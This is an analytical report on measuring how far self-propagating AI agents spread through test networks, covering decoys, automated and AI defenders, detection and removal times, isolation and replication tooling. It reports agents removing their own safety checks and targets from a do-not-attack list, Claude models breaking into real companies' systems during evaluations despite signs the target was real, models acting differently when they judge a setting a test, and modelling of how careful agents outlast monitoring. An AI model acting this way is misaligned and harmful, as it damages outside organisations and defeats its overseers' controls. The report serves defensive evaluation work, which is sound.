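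AISI has since built a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate Windows account systems, for corporate staff, management and research. The models started on the network without a login to any of the three systems and had to gain administrative control of the research one. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours.

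The network was more open than AISI intended. A router misconfiguration let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected services from their starting machine, without first capturing the outward-facing hosts. A routine scan from that machine would probably have missed the fault, because it mattered only when an agent falsified where a connection came from. So besides testing the firewall rules beforehand, evaluators need to check afterwards which route the agent took.

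Zero Energy's login setup could have made an agent's task easier or harder. Administrators had a dedicated workstation, which keeps their sessions off ordinary machines and leaves an agent fewer routes through the network. But AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored logins, because it worked poorly on the range's virtual machines. The network also had no real users, no legacy systems and no cloud-based login service of the kind most organisations rely on. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

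### Distractions and decoys

A working network is full of things unrelated to an attack, such as printer broadcasts, backup jobs, old websites and thousands of files. An agent loses time if it investigates them, so leaving them out of a test network inflates the measured spread.

The best evidence for this comes from Singer and colleagues' analysis of the strongest earlier system. In the two networks they examined in detail, between 47% and 90% of the system's actions, depending on the model and the network, were irrelevant to any working attack, such as guessing passwords or attacking services that had no weakness. In another network, one command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths, about a fifth of all the text the agent had accumulated by the end of the run. Such long output probably makes it harder for a model to keep to its plan, and a real file server could produce much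 more.

Decoys, such as fake servers or false passwords, are planted by defenders to distract attackers. They raise alerts, but they can also slow an agent even if nobody is watching. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) argues that an attacker may use much of a limited budget on fake hosts, though an agent, unlike a fixed script, can notice signs of deception and move on to other targets.

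Experiments with decoys have produced very different results. According to *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), AgentTrap placed false targets beside a real weakness and reduced attack success from 95.8% to 79.2%. Another system, AgentSnare, led agents step by step into a fake host, and none of them exploited the real target in three attempts at each of 15 tasks. If these results applied to the FakeCorp agent, AgentTrap would reduce R only from 5.4 to about 4.5, while AgentSnare would reduce it to zero.

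*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) offers a possible reason for the difference. Ghifiardi set up a mock records service that leaked a real access key and placed decoys around it. In two sessions, a small model ignored the decoys, read the leaked key and exported the records in six requests. In a larger experiment with an even smaller model, he compared three versions of the service over 20 sessions each. The agent succeeded every time when the leak was present and never after he removed it. When he replaced the leak with a false key, the agent used that key in 19 of the 20 sessions and never succeeded. A decoy is much harder for an agent to avoid when it is placed where the agent expects the route than when it is placed beside an open route.

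This evidence is limited to one service and two small models, but it suggests that the effect of decoys depends on the share of hosts that are exploitable. Every host in FakeCorp had a real weakness, so an agent would soon find something better than a decoy. If only one host in ten were exploitable, decoys could be the most promising targets the agent found. An evaluator who adds decoys to a network full of weak hosts may wrongly conclude that they don't work.

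The effect of decoys also depends on how long an agent spends on each one. If an evaluator added 11 fake hosts to FakeCorp's 33, a quarter of all targets would be fake. With 14 attempts per replica, R would then fall from 5.4 to about 4.1 if the agent spent as long on a fake host as on a real one, to 2.7 if it spent three times as long, and to only about 5.3 if it gave up in a tenth of the time.

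That time depends partly on the agent's instructions. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites one AI attack agent that identified open-source decoy systems in 97% of cases when its prompt covered how to detect them, and in 19% without that guidance. Published results for a network with decoys should therefore include what the agent was told about them.

### What users leave behind

Real users also make a network easier to attack, because they save passwords in files, stay logged in and forget old accounts. A test network without users lacks these openings unless the evaluator plants them, which lowers the measured spread. The Equifax password file is one example of such an opening. In their copy of that network, Singer and colleagues assumed that the file held only the database logins, because public reports don't say what else it contained. A real password file may be full of expired or unrelated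 entries, so it can waste an agent's time as well as help it.

An agent can also use what another attacker has left behind. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model that saved time and money by using a different model's earlier progress on the same system. A live network may contain such remains from a break-in that nobody fully cleaned up. In a test, they are usually contamination, and later runs will look faster if the evaluator doesn't reset every host between runs.

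There is more direct evidence for distraction than for leftover logins, because researchers have logged agents wasting effort in many runs. But a usable login can have a much larger effect. The table below uses the same 33 hosts and 62% chance of capturing each one. Distractions are assumed to halve the number of attempts, which cuts that chance to 38%. In the last row, three hosts in the first segment, none of them the gateway, also hold an administrator's login that works on 90% of all hosts and that the firewalls accept.

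| | Flat network | Three segments |
|---|---|---|
| No background activity | 20.5 | 13.7 |
| Distractions only | 12.7 | 6.5 |
| Distractions and the administrator's login | 25 | 24 |

Adding only the distractions roughly halves the spread in the segmented network. Adding the login as well raises it well above the original figure and removes nearly all the benefit of segmentation. The login has less effect in the flat network, where the agent could already attack every host. Leaving out background activity is therefore most likely to overstate the spread in a flat network full of planted weaknesses and to understate it in a patched, segmented one where a forgotten password may be the only way through.

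Nobody has tested the assumptions behind these numbers. None of the experiments described here ran the same network with and without simulated users. A live network, like the one in the study of the AI agent ARTEMIS, has real users, but an evaluator can't remove them to measure their effect. In an emulated network, an evaluator can make the comparison by running the same hosts empty, then with extra services and traffic, and then with saved passwords and open sessions as well. Adding only traffic would bias the result downwards, because it would distract the agent without giving it the passwords and sessions that could help it spread.

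The simulated users need to behave like staff. Simple scripts can log in, open files and send email on a schedule, but they leave only the traces their author thought to include. Language models could produce more varied behaviour, but they make different mistakes from people. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, an AI agent playing a legitimate user had the correct key in its instructions but picked up and used a false one, and the system cut it off as an intruder.

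## Adding monitoring and defenders

Ghifiardi's system mistakenly cut off a legitimate user, and other defences make similar errors. An evaluator who adds defences to a test network therefore has to measure the disruption they cause as well as the attacks they stop. A test without defences is simpler, but it can't show whether an agent would outlast people trying to get rid of it, because nobody removes the agent's copies.

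### Four levels of defence

| Defence in the test | What the result can show | Main cost | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Whether the agent can spread unopposed | None | Only the agent's own behaviour varies |
| Logs scored after the run | Whether a given detector would have noticed the agent, and when | Sensors, storage and analysis | As good as with no defence, and the same logs can be scored again |
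| Automatic blocking | How far the agent spreads against a stated set of rules | Tuning the rules and simulating users who set off false alarms | The rules stay the same, but the runs differ |
| People or AI systems that respond | How far the agent spreads against those particular responders | Staff time or model fees | Poorest, because responders make different choices each time |

Scoring logs is the easiest addition. The evaluator runs a detector over the recorded activity and notes when it would have first raised an alert about each copy. To estimate the effect on spread, the evaluator can delete each copy from the record at the time a defender would have removed it, along with any descendants created after that time. This may delete too many copies, because another copy might have taken over the same hosts, or too few, because a defender who found one copy would probably search for others.

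How much monitoring catches depends heavily on the detector. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an exercise in which staff used several frontier models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of AISI's research platform, which had the same detection systems as the live version. Autonomous agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data that a researcher shouldn't see. One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity. A more advanced system, with sensors on the hosts, flagged some of the aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to take on other credentials. AISI gives no detection rate or detection time, so the exercise can't be used to estimate how long a copy of an agent would survive. A published test should name its detectors and list what they caught, because "monitoring was on" would describe both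 systems.

Automatic blocking goes further because it changes the course of the run. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a network of 37 virtual machines. An automated attack tool, not a language model, had two hours to work through the network while simulated employees sent email, opened files and used internal websites. The defending program could shut down a host or cut its traffic to other parts of the network.

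Nyberg and colleagues penalized the defender for every host that the attacker controlled or that the defender shut down or cut off. The penalty grew with time and with the host's importance. The table gives average penalties with simulated users present. The exploring attacker roamed widely, while the guided attacker kept to the fastest route to one target.

| Defender | Attack damage, exploring attacker | Disruption, exploring attacker | Total, exploring attacker | Total, guided attacker |
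|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Simple rule that acts on every alert | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Trained program | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Program trained with false alarms | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 | 2,956 |

The simple rule prevented 81% of the exploring attacker's damage, but it disrupted so much ordinary work that damage and disruption together totalled more than with no defence. People prevented slightly more damage and caused about a tenth as much disruption. Against the guided attacker, no program did better than leaving the network undefended. These totals depend on how the scoring weighs a captured host against one that is switched off, but any organisation has to make that trade-off. A defender that shut everything down would get a perfect score on a test that counts only captured hosts.

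Simulated users made the defender's job harder. They roughly doubled the rate of false alarms, from 1.7% to 3.3% per attack step in each time step. Against the guided attacker, they raised the measured disruption from the simple rule from 3,790 to 8,046 and the attack damage from 931 to 1,479. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that the attacker may have gained time while the defender dealt with false alarms. An evaluator who adds automatic blocking to a network without users would therefore overestimate the defence and underestimate the spread.

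Results can vary between runs even when the defending program follows fixed rules. Nyberg and colleagues restored the network from a snapshot before each run, and their programs always gave the same response to the same input. Even so, the cost for the program trained with false alarms averaged 8,597 against the exploring attacker, with a standard deviation of 4,745. The attacker took different routes, and small differences in what the program observed could lead to very different responses.

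Human defenders add another source of variation. Only five people took part, three against the guided attacker and two against the exploring one, which is too few to estimate how much people differ. Unlike a virtual machine, a person can't be reset between runs, so each run needs either a new defender or an adjustment for what the defender learned in earlier runs. Staffing is also expensive. Keeping one person on duty around the clock for 15 seven-day runs, the length used in FakeCorp, would take 2,520 hours, more than a year's work for a full-time employee.

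### Removal time and R

In the formula R = s·p·L/τ, defenders who remove copies shorten L, the average time a copy survives. That time runs from the copy's start to its removal, including the hours an alert waits for someone to read it. The next table uses the FakeCorp agent's success rate of 0.39 and assumes each attempt takes 12 hours.

| Average time to removal | R with every host exploitable | R with one host in five exploitable | R with one host in ten exploitable |
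|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 1 day | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 2 days | 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 7 days | 5.4 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| 10 days | 7.7 | 1.5 | 0.77 |

With every host exploitable, the agent dies out if defenders remove each copy after a day and spreads rapidly if they take a week.

The formula also implies that, early in an outbreak, a copy produces one new copy every τ/(s·p) hours on average. Defenders have to remove it sooner than that to keep R below 1. For the FakeCorp agent, this deadline is about 31 hours if every host is exploitable, 6.4 days if one in five is, and almost 13 days if one in ten is. Patching and fast removal can therefore partly replace each other. If attempts take 28 hours, as the total number of attempts in FakeCorp suggests, the 31-hour deadline rises to about three days.

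Removing an agent from a host works only if the host stays clean. If another copy retakes the host the next day, the defender has gained one day. A test should therefore count how often agents retake cleaned hosts.

### Reaction time and coverage against earlier worms

Moore, Shannon and colleagues worked out similar deadlines for conventional worms in *Internet Quarantine* (2003). They simulated a worm like Code Red spreading among 360,000 vulnerable hosts and measured how many it infected in 24 hours under two kinds of defence. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from hosts that defenders have identified as infected. Content filtering blocks any traffic containing the worm's recognisable code, whichever host sends it. In the first simulations, every host on the internet received the defence at the same time.

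Blacklisting kept infections below 1% only if defenders reacted to each infected host within 20 minutes. The reasoning is the same as for the 31-hour deadline. Each copy tried 10 addresses per second, and 360,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses were vulnerable, so a copy found a new victim about every 20 minutes. If defenders took longer than that, the average copy infected at least one more host before they blocked it.

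Content filtering gave defenders two hours to react, because recognising the worm once was enough to stop every copy. Defenders had less time with either method against a worm that tried 100 addresses per second. To keep that worm to 10% of hosts, they had to react within 3 minutes with blacklisting or 18 minutes with content filtering.

Filtering would probably lose much of its advantage against an AI agent. Moore and colleagues assumed that the worm's content stayed the same, and noted that if every copy looked different, filtering would work no better than blacklisting. An agent writes a new attack for each host, but its copies may still share other features, such as the harness files they install, so detecting one might expose many others. An evaluator can check this by testing whether a rule written from the first copy's logs also detects the others.

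Partial coverage weakened the defence considerably. With a two-hour reaction time, filtering at 75% of customer networks still let the worm infect more than a quarter of vulnerable hosts. Filtering by the 40 best-connected internet providers kept infections below 5%, because those providers carry most of the traffic between other networks. But a worm ten times as fast as Code Red infected at least 18% of hosts even when the top 100 providers filtered it, however quickly they reacted. It spread through the fraction of a percent of routes they didn't cover.

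The same problem can arise inside one organisation. Suppose defenders monitor 90% of hosts and remove copies there after a day, but copies on the other 10%, perhaps printers and forgotten servers, survive for a week. If each attempt takes 12 hours, a copy makes 2 attempts on a monitored host and 14 on an unmonitored one. The average is 3.2 attempts, so R is about 1.2 when every host is exploitable. Defenders would have to monitor about 95% of hosts to bring R down to 1. A test with a sensor on every machine would therefore understate the spread.

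Two groups of hosts can sustain an outbreak together when neither could alone. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers for harmful instructions that pass between AI agents. Each group's own reproduction number is below 1, but spread back and forth between the groups raises the combined number to 1.092. Isolating the groups and limiting how long the instructions persist reduces it to 0.381. Evaluators who remove copies at different speeds on different kinds of host should therefore record which kind each copy came from and which kind it attacked, so that they can calculate the combined number.

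### Would defenders notice in time?

If the 10-day median for detecting an intrusion applied to the FakeCorp agent, most organisations would still be unaware of it on about day five, when it had half of their hosts. Guan and colleagues are more hopeful about the agent's pace, writing that it gives defenders more time than a worm with fixed exploits would, although they expect faster models to reduce that time.

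The 10-day median may be too long for this kind of attack. It covers many kinds of intrusion, including those where attackers try to stay hidden, whereas the FakeCorp agent did not try to hide and kept adding copies that someone could notice. If each copy has a constant chance of discovery of about 6.7% per day, the median time to discover a single copy is 10 days. If the number of copies also grows by 3.3 per day, roughly the early rate in FakeCorp, the median time until someone notices any copy falls to about 2.2 days, when there would be about eight copies.

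This estimate assumes that defenders have an independent chance of noticing each copy. If a detector misses everything the agent does, as AISI's basic alerting system did, eight copies are no easier to detect than one. Hosts without sensors would also lengthen the delay.

Defenders also need time to remove an agent after discovering it. Code Red was extremely conspicuous, yet Moore and colleagues report that administrators could not routinely intervene within 24 hours, and that most hosts took 16 days to eliminate the flaw. Those figures are from 2001, and many organisations can now isolate a computer remotely in minutes, but an evaluator should still not use detection time as L without adding response time.

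L is also unlikely to stay constant during an outbreak. The first copies may survive for days because nobody is looking for them, while later ones face a team that knows what to search for. An evaluator can represent this by delaying the start of the response and repeating the test with different delays, such as one, three and ten days. Conspicuous activity can also give agents away, as in AISI's own incident in July 2026, which it discovered when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems.

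### AI agents against AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct tests of AI agents against live defences. The tests ran the same attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, with and without AI defenders. The defenders could change passwords, add firewall rules, stop programs and isolate hosts. Some ran on Opus 4.6 and others on alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

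Two of the test networks came from Singer and colleagues' MHBench. In these, the attacker had 60 minutes to collect flags, which are markers placed on target hosts. Two larger networks came from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for governments and armed forces. In those, the attacker had to gain full control of hosts and had no fixed time limit.

| Network | Defender | Attacker's result |
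|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 hosts | None | 6 of 6 flags |
| | On one web server | 4 of 6 |
| | On every host, or one with access to all hosts | 0 of 6 |
| MHBench, 30 hosts | None | 20 of 30 flags |
| | On one host, in three different positions | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| | On every host, or one with access to all hosts | 0 of 30 |
| Company network, 13 hosts found | None | 11 hosts in 4 h 11 min |
| | Opus 4.6 | 6 hosts in 12 h 9 min |
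| | alias2-mini | 11 hosts in 4 h 45 min |
| Two organisations, 15 hosts | None | 16 hosts, including some outside the original 15, in about 48 hours over several sessions |
| | Opus 4.6 | 0 hosts in 6 h 53 min |
| | alias2-mini | 0 hosts in 4 h 39 min |

The paper summarises these results by saying that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%. The 55% comes from the company network, where the attacker captured six hosts with a defender present and 11 without one. The range leaves out less effective defences, including the lone defender that still let the attacker take four of six flags and the alias2-mini defender that saved no hosts on the company network.

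Coverage mattered as much here as it had for Code Red. In the 30-host network, a defender on one of the ten similar web servers left the other nine open to the same attack. Defenders that could protect every host stopped the attacker, but in that network they did so by making every server unreachable to both staff and the attacker. Nyberg and colleagues would have penalized that disruption heavily. An evaluator can check for such disruption by having a script use each service throughout the run and reporting how many services stayed available.

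Most of this protection came from hardening hosts before the attacker reached them, which reduced the exploitable share s. Hardening is a legitimate defence, but its success here provides little evidence about L. On the six-host network, for example, the central defender finished hardening within three minutes, while the attacker had needed 29 minutes to collect its first flag when there was no defender. Defenders on the CYBER RANGES networks had a 30-minute head start, the administrator passwords and a full description of the network. A real team may know its network that well, but it seldom has 30 minutes' warning of an attack.

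The comparisons on the larger networks are weaker than they look in the table, because each defended condition had only one run. On the company network, an earlier undefended session had also ended with six hosts, after some workstations crashed. The drop from 11 hosts to six may therefore be partly chance, although chance is a less likely explanation for the tripling of the time. On the network of two organisations, the 16 hosts came from several sessions. Single undefended sessions of about 4, 10 and 11 hours ended with three, three and eight hosts. These are a fairer comparison for the defended runs, which lasted five to seven hours, and they make the defenders' effect look smaller.

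The alias2-mini defender also deserves little credit for its clean result on that network. It put firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the hosts under attack. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the attacker's failure mainly to strong passwords and limits on login attempts that were there from the start. An evaluator who had counted only captured hosts would have wrongly credited the defender.

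Opus 4.6 did better on the same network. It detected the attacker after 32 minutes and finished blocking it after 48. The attacker tried to get around the block for the remaining six hours but failed. If defenders removed every FakeCorp copy in 48 minutes, the average copy would be gone before finishing a tenth of its first attempt, and spread would stop almost immediately. But Opus 4.6 only had to block one machine, which had not yet taken any hosts. Removing 20 copies from inside a network, some of them on the defenders' own servers, would be much harder, and nobody has published a test of it.

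Detecting an attack sooner did not always help. On the company network, alias2-mini noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took about two hours. But alias2-mini left the important passwords unchanged and locked itself out of its machine in the fourth hour. Opus 4.6 changed the passwords of the main account system but left the default ones on the monitoring software, and the attacker recovered the new passwords from the monitoring records. Monitoring software can give an attacker another way in, and a test network that omits it or puts it out of the attacker's reach excludes that route.

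AI defenders are cheap enough to run many times. In the 30-host network, one Opus 4.6 defender with access to all hosts cost $1.31 for the hour, and 30 separate defenders cost $63. Their results are harder to repeat than those of fixed rules, because a model may respond differently to the same alert, and a result from one model may not hold for its successor. AI defenders also create extra work for the evaluator, because some blocked attackers began to target the test platform itself and the researchers had to restrict the targets in the attackers' instructions.

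Most of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, a security company, and the others at CYBER RANGES, so both employers have a commercial interest in this kind of test. The detailed results still report the defenders' failures openly. They support a narrower conclusion than the one in the summary: a well-informed defender with access to every host can stop a strong agent in a small network, but a badly placed or careless defender may make no difference.

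### Conspicuous and careful agents

Leaving defenders out of a test overstates how far an agent would spread, but adding them can lead to an underestimate if the agent has no reason to be discreet. The FakeCorp agent left consistent traces on the network, which Guan and colleagues call concrete targets for monitoring. If defenders had caught it easily, the test would have shown that they could stop this prototype, but a more careful agent might last longer. Guan and colleagues expect that a future attacker could use the same reasoning ability to avoid detection.

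Being careful also slows an agent down. Suppose a conspicuous agent makes an attempt every 12 hours and defenders remove its copies after one day. A careful version needs 24 hours per attempt, but its copies survive for seven days. If both succeed in 39% of attempts and every host is exploitable, the conspicuous agent makes two attempts per copy and has an R of 0.77. The careful one makes seven and has an R of 2.7, so only the careful agent could sustain its spread. In a seven-day test without defenders, the conspicuous agent would appear more dangerous because it would make twice as many attempts.

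An evaluator can test for this by running the agent under two sets of instructions, one that doesn't mention detection and one that tells it to avoid notice, each with and without defenders. The runs without defenders show how much speed the agent loses by being careful, and the runs with defenders show whether its copies survive long enough to make up for the lost speed. If the budget covers only one condition with defenders, the evaluator should report what the agent knew about the defences and whether anyone had asked it to avoid them.

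## Isolation, time limits and supplied tools

Two evaluators could build the same hosts, connect them the same way and still measure different amounts of spread, because they also have to choose what the agent can download, how long it runs, which tools it starts with and how to count its copies.

### A stand-in for the internet

An agent on a working network can often download the software it needs, but an evaluator can't let a self-spreading program reach the real internet. Guan and colleagues stored a collection of software packages before the experiment and placed a server between FakeCorp and the internet that answered download requests with packages from the collection. To the agent, this looked like ordinary internet access, except that requests for anything outside the collection returned an error.

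This stand-in can lower the measured spread. An agent can't get a package the researchers didn't foresee it needing, and it can't search the web for help. It also can't rent processors or use stolen accounts with commercial AI providers, which Guan and colleagues think a future worm might do.

The package collection can also raise the measured spread. The agent's own software depends on certain packages, and the researchers could make sure that the collection held them. Many real servers can't download anything from the internet, so a copy there would have to bring its packages along or get them from another host. The agent also had a searchable collection of vulnerability reports, so it didn't have to find them itself. An evaluator can estimate how much the package collection lowers the measured spread by recording every refused download and checking how often the attempt then failed. Blocking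 downloads on some of the servers would help to estimate how much the collection raises it.

Isolation also has to withstand an agent with full administrative rights, which can switch off any safeguard on a host it controls. Guan and colleagues therefore enforced the isolation on the physical servers that ran the virtual machines. These servers blocked all traffic that the researchers had not explicitly allowed, and a separate program kept checking that the rules were still in place.

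The agent did interfere with weaker safeguards inside its own code. At times it removed its next target from a list of addresses it must not attack, though the outer controls stopped the resulting traffic. Another safeguard checked that the program was running inside a virtual machine, so that a researcher couldn't accidentally launch it elsewhere. In early experiments, this check failed on two operating systems and shut down new copies as they started. Several times, the parent copy removed the check and tried again successfully. Otherwise, the check would have reduced the number of copies for a reason that doesn't exist in a real network.

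A more serious mistake made spreading much too easy in one run. The researchers accidentally packaged FakeCorp's configuration file, including its administrator passwords, with the worm's code. The agent found the passwords, shared them among its copies and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers tried to stop every copy but missed one, which still had the passwords and started a second wave. They excluded this run from their results and report that the agent found no such passwords in any other run. Evaluators can prevent such leaks by searching the agent's files for the test network's passwords before each run.

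### Test networks that were online by mistake

In 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The prompts had said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests had left it connected to the internet, and no one had noticed. Anthropic later found a fourth incident among transcripts that the first review had missed.

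| Model | What happened | What the model did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | The fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and the model took passwords and customer or business records from that company | Said that the company was real but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | The model published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 outside systems ran it | Mostly described the internet as simulated and continued |
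| Internal research model, one run | The model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, one run | The model broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

These seven runs don't give the rate at which agents leave a connected test network, because Claude may have had no opportunity to reach the internet in many of the 141,006 runs. But they do show that a fault can go undetected for months. The fourth incident dates from January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by its July report had not noticed the break-ins. In AISI's incident, by contrast, the evaluators knew about the connection because they had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's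 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

An unintended connection also spoils the measurement. Mythos 5 spent most of the 1,881 actions in its run trying to publish its package, including searching for an email address and a phone number to register with. If a self-propagation test went wrong in this way, the evaluator would learn little about spread through the network they had built, even if nobody outside came to harm.

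Realistic names were part of the problem. Some domain endings, such as .test, are permanently reserved for testing, but they make it obvious that the company is fictional. An evaluator who wants a convincing name can register it first so that nobody else owns the matching website. Realistic addresses are less of a problem because real offices already use private address ranges that don't work on the public internet. To check that the network is isolated, the evaluator can try to connect to outside systems from every host before the agent starts and again during the run.

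Faulty targets add to the danger. In the Opus 4.7 runs, the model had trouble reaching its simulated target and then found the real company online. The internal research model also looked elsewhere when it couldn't reach its target. Checking that every intended target works therefore protects outsiders as well as the test result. Letting the agent end a hopeless run might have helped in the fourth incident.

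None of the four prompts said which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic thinks a clear statement would probably have kept Claude off the internet, but its later experiments suggest that evaluators shouldn't rely on one. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and added a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder came just before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A statement at the very start might work better, since the replayed model had already left its test environment. Even so, a self-propagating agent may work for days after reading its instructions, so an evaluator needs controls that don't depend on those instructions.

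### Behaviour under test

An agent may behave differently if it treats its surroundings as a test, and evaluators can't rely on asking it whether it does. In July, Anthropic wrote that models that had attacked real systems did so because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic has since withdrawn that explanation as too strong, because it relied on the models' written reasoning.

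To compare this reasoning with the evidence the model had seen, Anthropic showed the output of each Mythos 5 action, without the rest of the run, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly said so after only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic then replayed the run from a point just before the model committed to publishing the package. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, the model said it might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, the same share as before. The model stopped publishing by the original route only when it was told explicitly that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

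Opus 4.7 had already accepted that its target was real, but it attacked much less often when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. A test prompt usually implies authorisation, which may affect a model's willingness to attack even if it believes the network is real.

In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because they were correct, Anthropic is cautious about what these rates imply for live networks.

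A self-propagation test would overstate how far a model would spread elsewhere if the model attacked more freely because it considered the network a simulation, and understate it if the model noticed the simulation and refused to continue, as some did in RepliBench. The effect matters less in a forecast about a human attacker, who could also tell the model that the network is a simulation.

Whether a model can recognise a test matters much more for an agent that spreads on its own initiative. Air and colleagues note that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, although models became much better at the task. This is somewhat reassuring, but if models recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them, they might act differently elsewhere.

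No published study compares how far the same agent spreads when its prompt describes the network as a test and when it doesn't. An evaluator could run this comparison in an emulated network by changing only that part of the prompt and counting refusals separately from failed attacks.

### Step and time limits

Tests also differ greatly in how long they let an agent work. Fudan researchers allowed 160 steps and three hours, while each FakeCorp run lasted seven days. Three hours can be enough to complete one set task, but it's far too short to test an agent that spreads as slowly as the one in FakeCorp. At its early rate of about 3.3 new hosts per day, that agent would have reached an average of 0.4 new hosts in three hours. Most runs would have ended with no copies, and an evaluator might have concluded that the agent couldn't spread.

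The limit of 160 steps would also have ended the attack early. In FakeCorp, each target required hundreds of queries to the language model, and a single step could involve five or more, including one to plan, one to act and one to judge progress. If a target took 300 queries and each step used five, the agent would need 60 steps per target and could cover fewer than three targets within the limit.

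Short time limits especially penalise an agent that relies on repeated attempts. The table estimates this effect using the success rates that Guan and colleagues give for each host. It compares the number of hosts the agent would control after one attempt on each with the number it controlled after seven days.

| Success rate per attempt | Hosts | Controlled after one attempt each (estimate) | Controlled after seven days |
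|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 16 | 11.6 | 14.5 |
| 22% to 44% | 11 | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| Below 13% | 6 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| All hosts | 33 | 15.8 | 23.0 |

Repeated attempts added about seven hosts, half of them from the middle group, where retrying nearly doubled the number captured. Retrying helped much less on the six hardest hosts, which took up almost a third of all attempts and yielded about one host per run. The estimate of 15.8 hosts for a single round assumes that first attempts succeed as often as later ones. If shared passwords made later attempts easier, the true number would be lower.

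A time limit that suits one agent may be far too short for another. Air and colleagues measured 30 to 60 minutes per replication, so three hours would allow their agents three to six rounds. In FakeCorp, a chain of about five generations took up to seven days. Evaluators can run a short trial to measure how long an attempt takes, then set a limit that allows many attempts. The type of limit also matters, because faster processors help an agent under a time limit but not under a step limit.

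A long time limit can inflate the result if nobody removes copies during the test, because the agent gets retries that defenders might have prevented. If the evaluator expects defenders to remove each copy after two days, each copy should get two days, even if the whole run lasts longer. Ending the whole run after two days would give later copies too little time.

The end of a run can also distort the reproduction number R. Every replica except the first has exactly one parent, so a run that ends with 21 replicas contains 20 that came from another replica, an average of 20/21, or 0.95, new replicas each. This average is always below 1, however fast the agent was spreading, because it includes recent replicas that had no time to reproduce. To avoid this error, the evaluator can count the new replicas that each replica produces within a set period after it starts, such as two days. The average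 should then cover only replicas that started at least two days before the run ended.

### Ready-made replication tools

The FakeCorp agent's 88% replication rate depended on purpose-built tools, which packaged its code, installed the software it needed and launched the new copy. Guan and colleagues don't report a success rate without these tools, so the exact size of the tools' contribution is unknown.

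Agents in the tests by Air and colleagues had to install a language model on the target themselves, so the results give a rough idea of how often that step succeeds. Among runs that gained full control, 83% produced a working copy with Claude Opus 4.6, 57% with Qwen3.6-27B and 30% with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The next table applies the two lower rates to the estimate of R for FakeCorp, assuming a 44% chance of gaining control and 14 attempts per replica.

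| Share of controlled hosts that become copies | R with every host exploitable | R with one host in five exploitable |
|---|---|---|
| 88%, with the supplied tools | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| 57% | 3.5 | 0.70 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 0.37 |

These lower rates are probably underestimates for most FakeCorp copies, which used a model running elsewhere and didn't have to install one. But they show that the tools could determine whether spread sustains itself when few hosts are exploitable, and that the tools matter less when many are.

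Whether supplying the tools inflates the result depends on who starts the spread. Air and colleagues distinguish between people who deliberately release a self-replicating agent and an agent that replicates on its own initiative. A person who releases a worm would normally prepare its copying routine beforehand, as people who wrote conventional worms did, so supplying the tools is realistic in that case and withholding them would understate the danger. An agent acting on its own initiative would have no such preparation, so a test that supplied the tools would overstate its spread.

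Even then, the agent might need to solve the problem only once, because it could write a working installation script on the first host and pass it to every later copy. An evaluator can test this by starting the agent without replication tools, letting its copies inherit whatever it builds and recording how long the first successful copy takes.

A prepared attacker also wouldn't know every detail of the victim's network. Guan and colleagues designed parts of their harness around failures they had seen during development. If an evaluator refines the tools on the same hosts used in the final test, the success rate may be higher than on unfamiliar hosts. Testing on some hosts kept out of development would reveal any difference.

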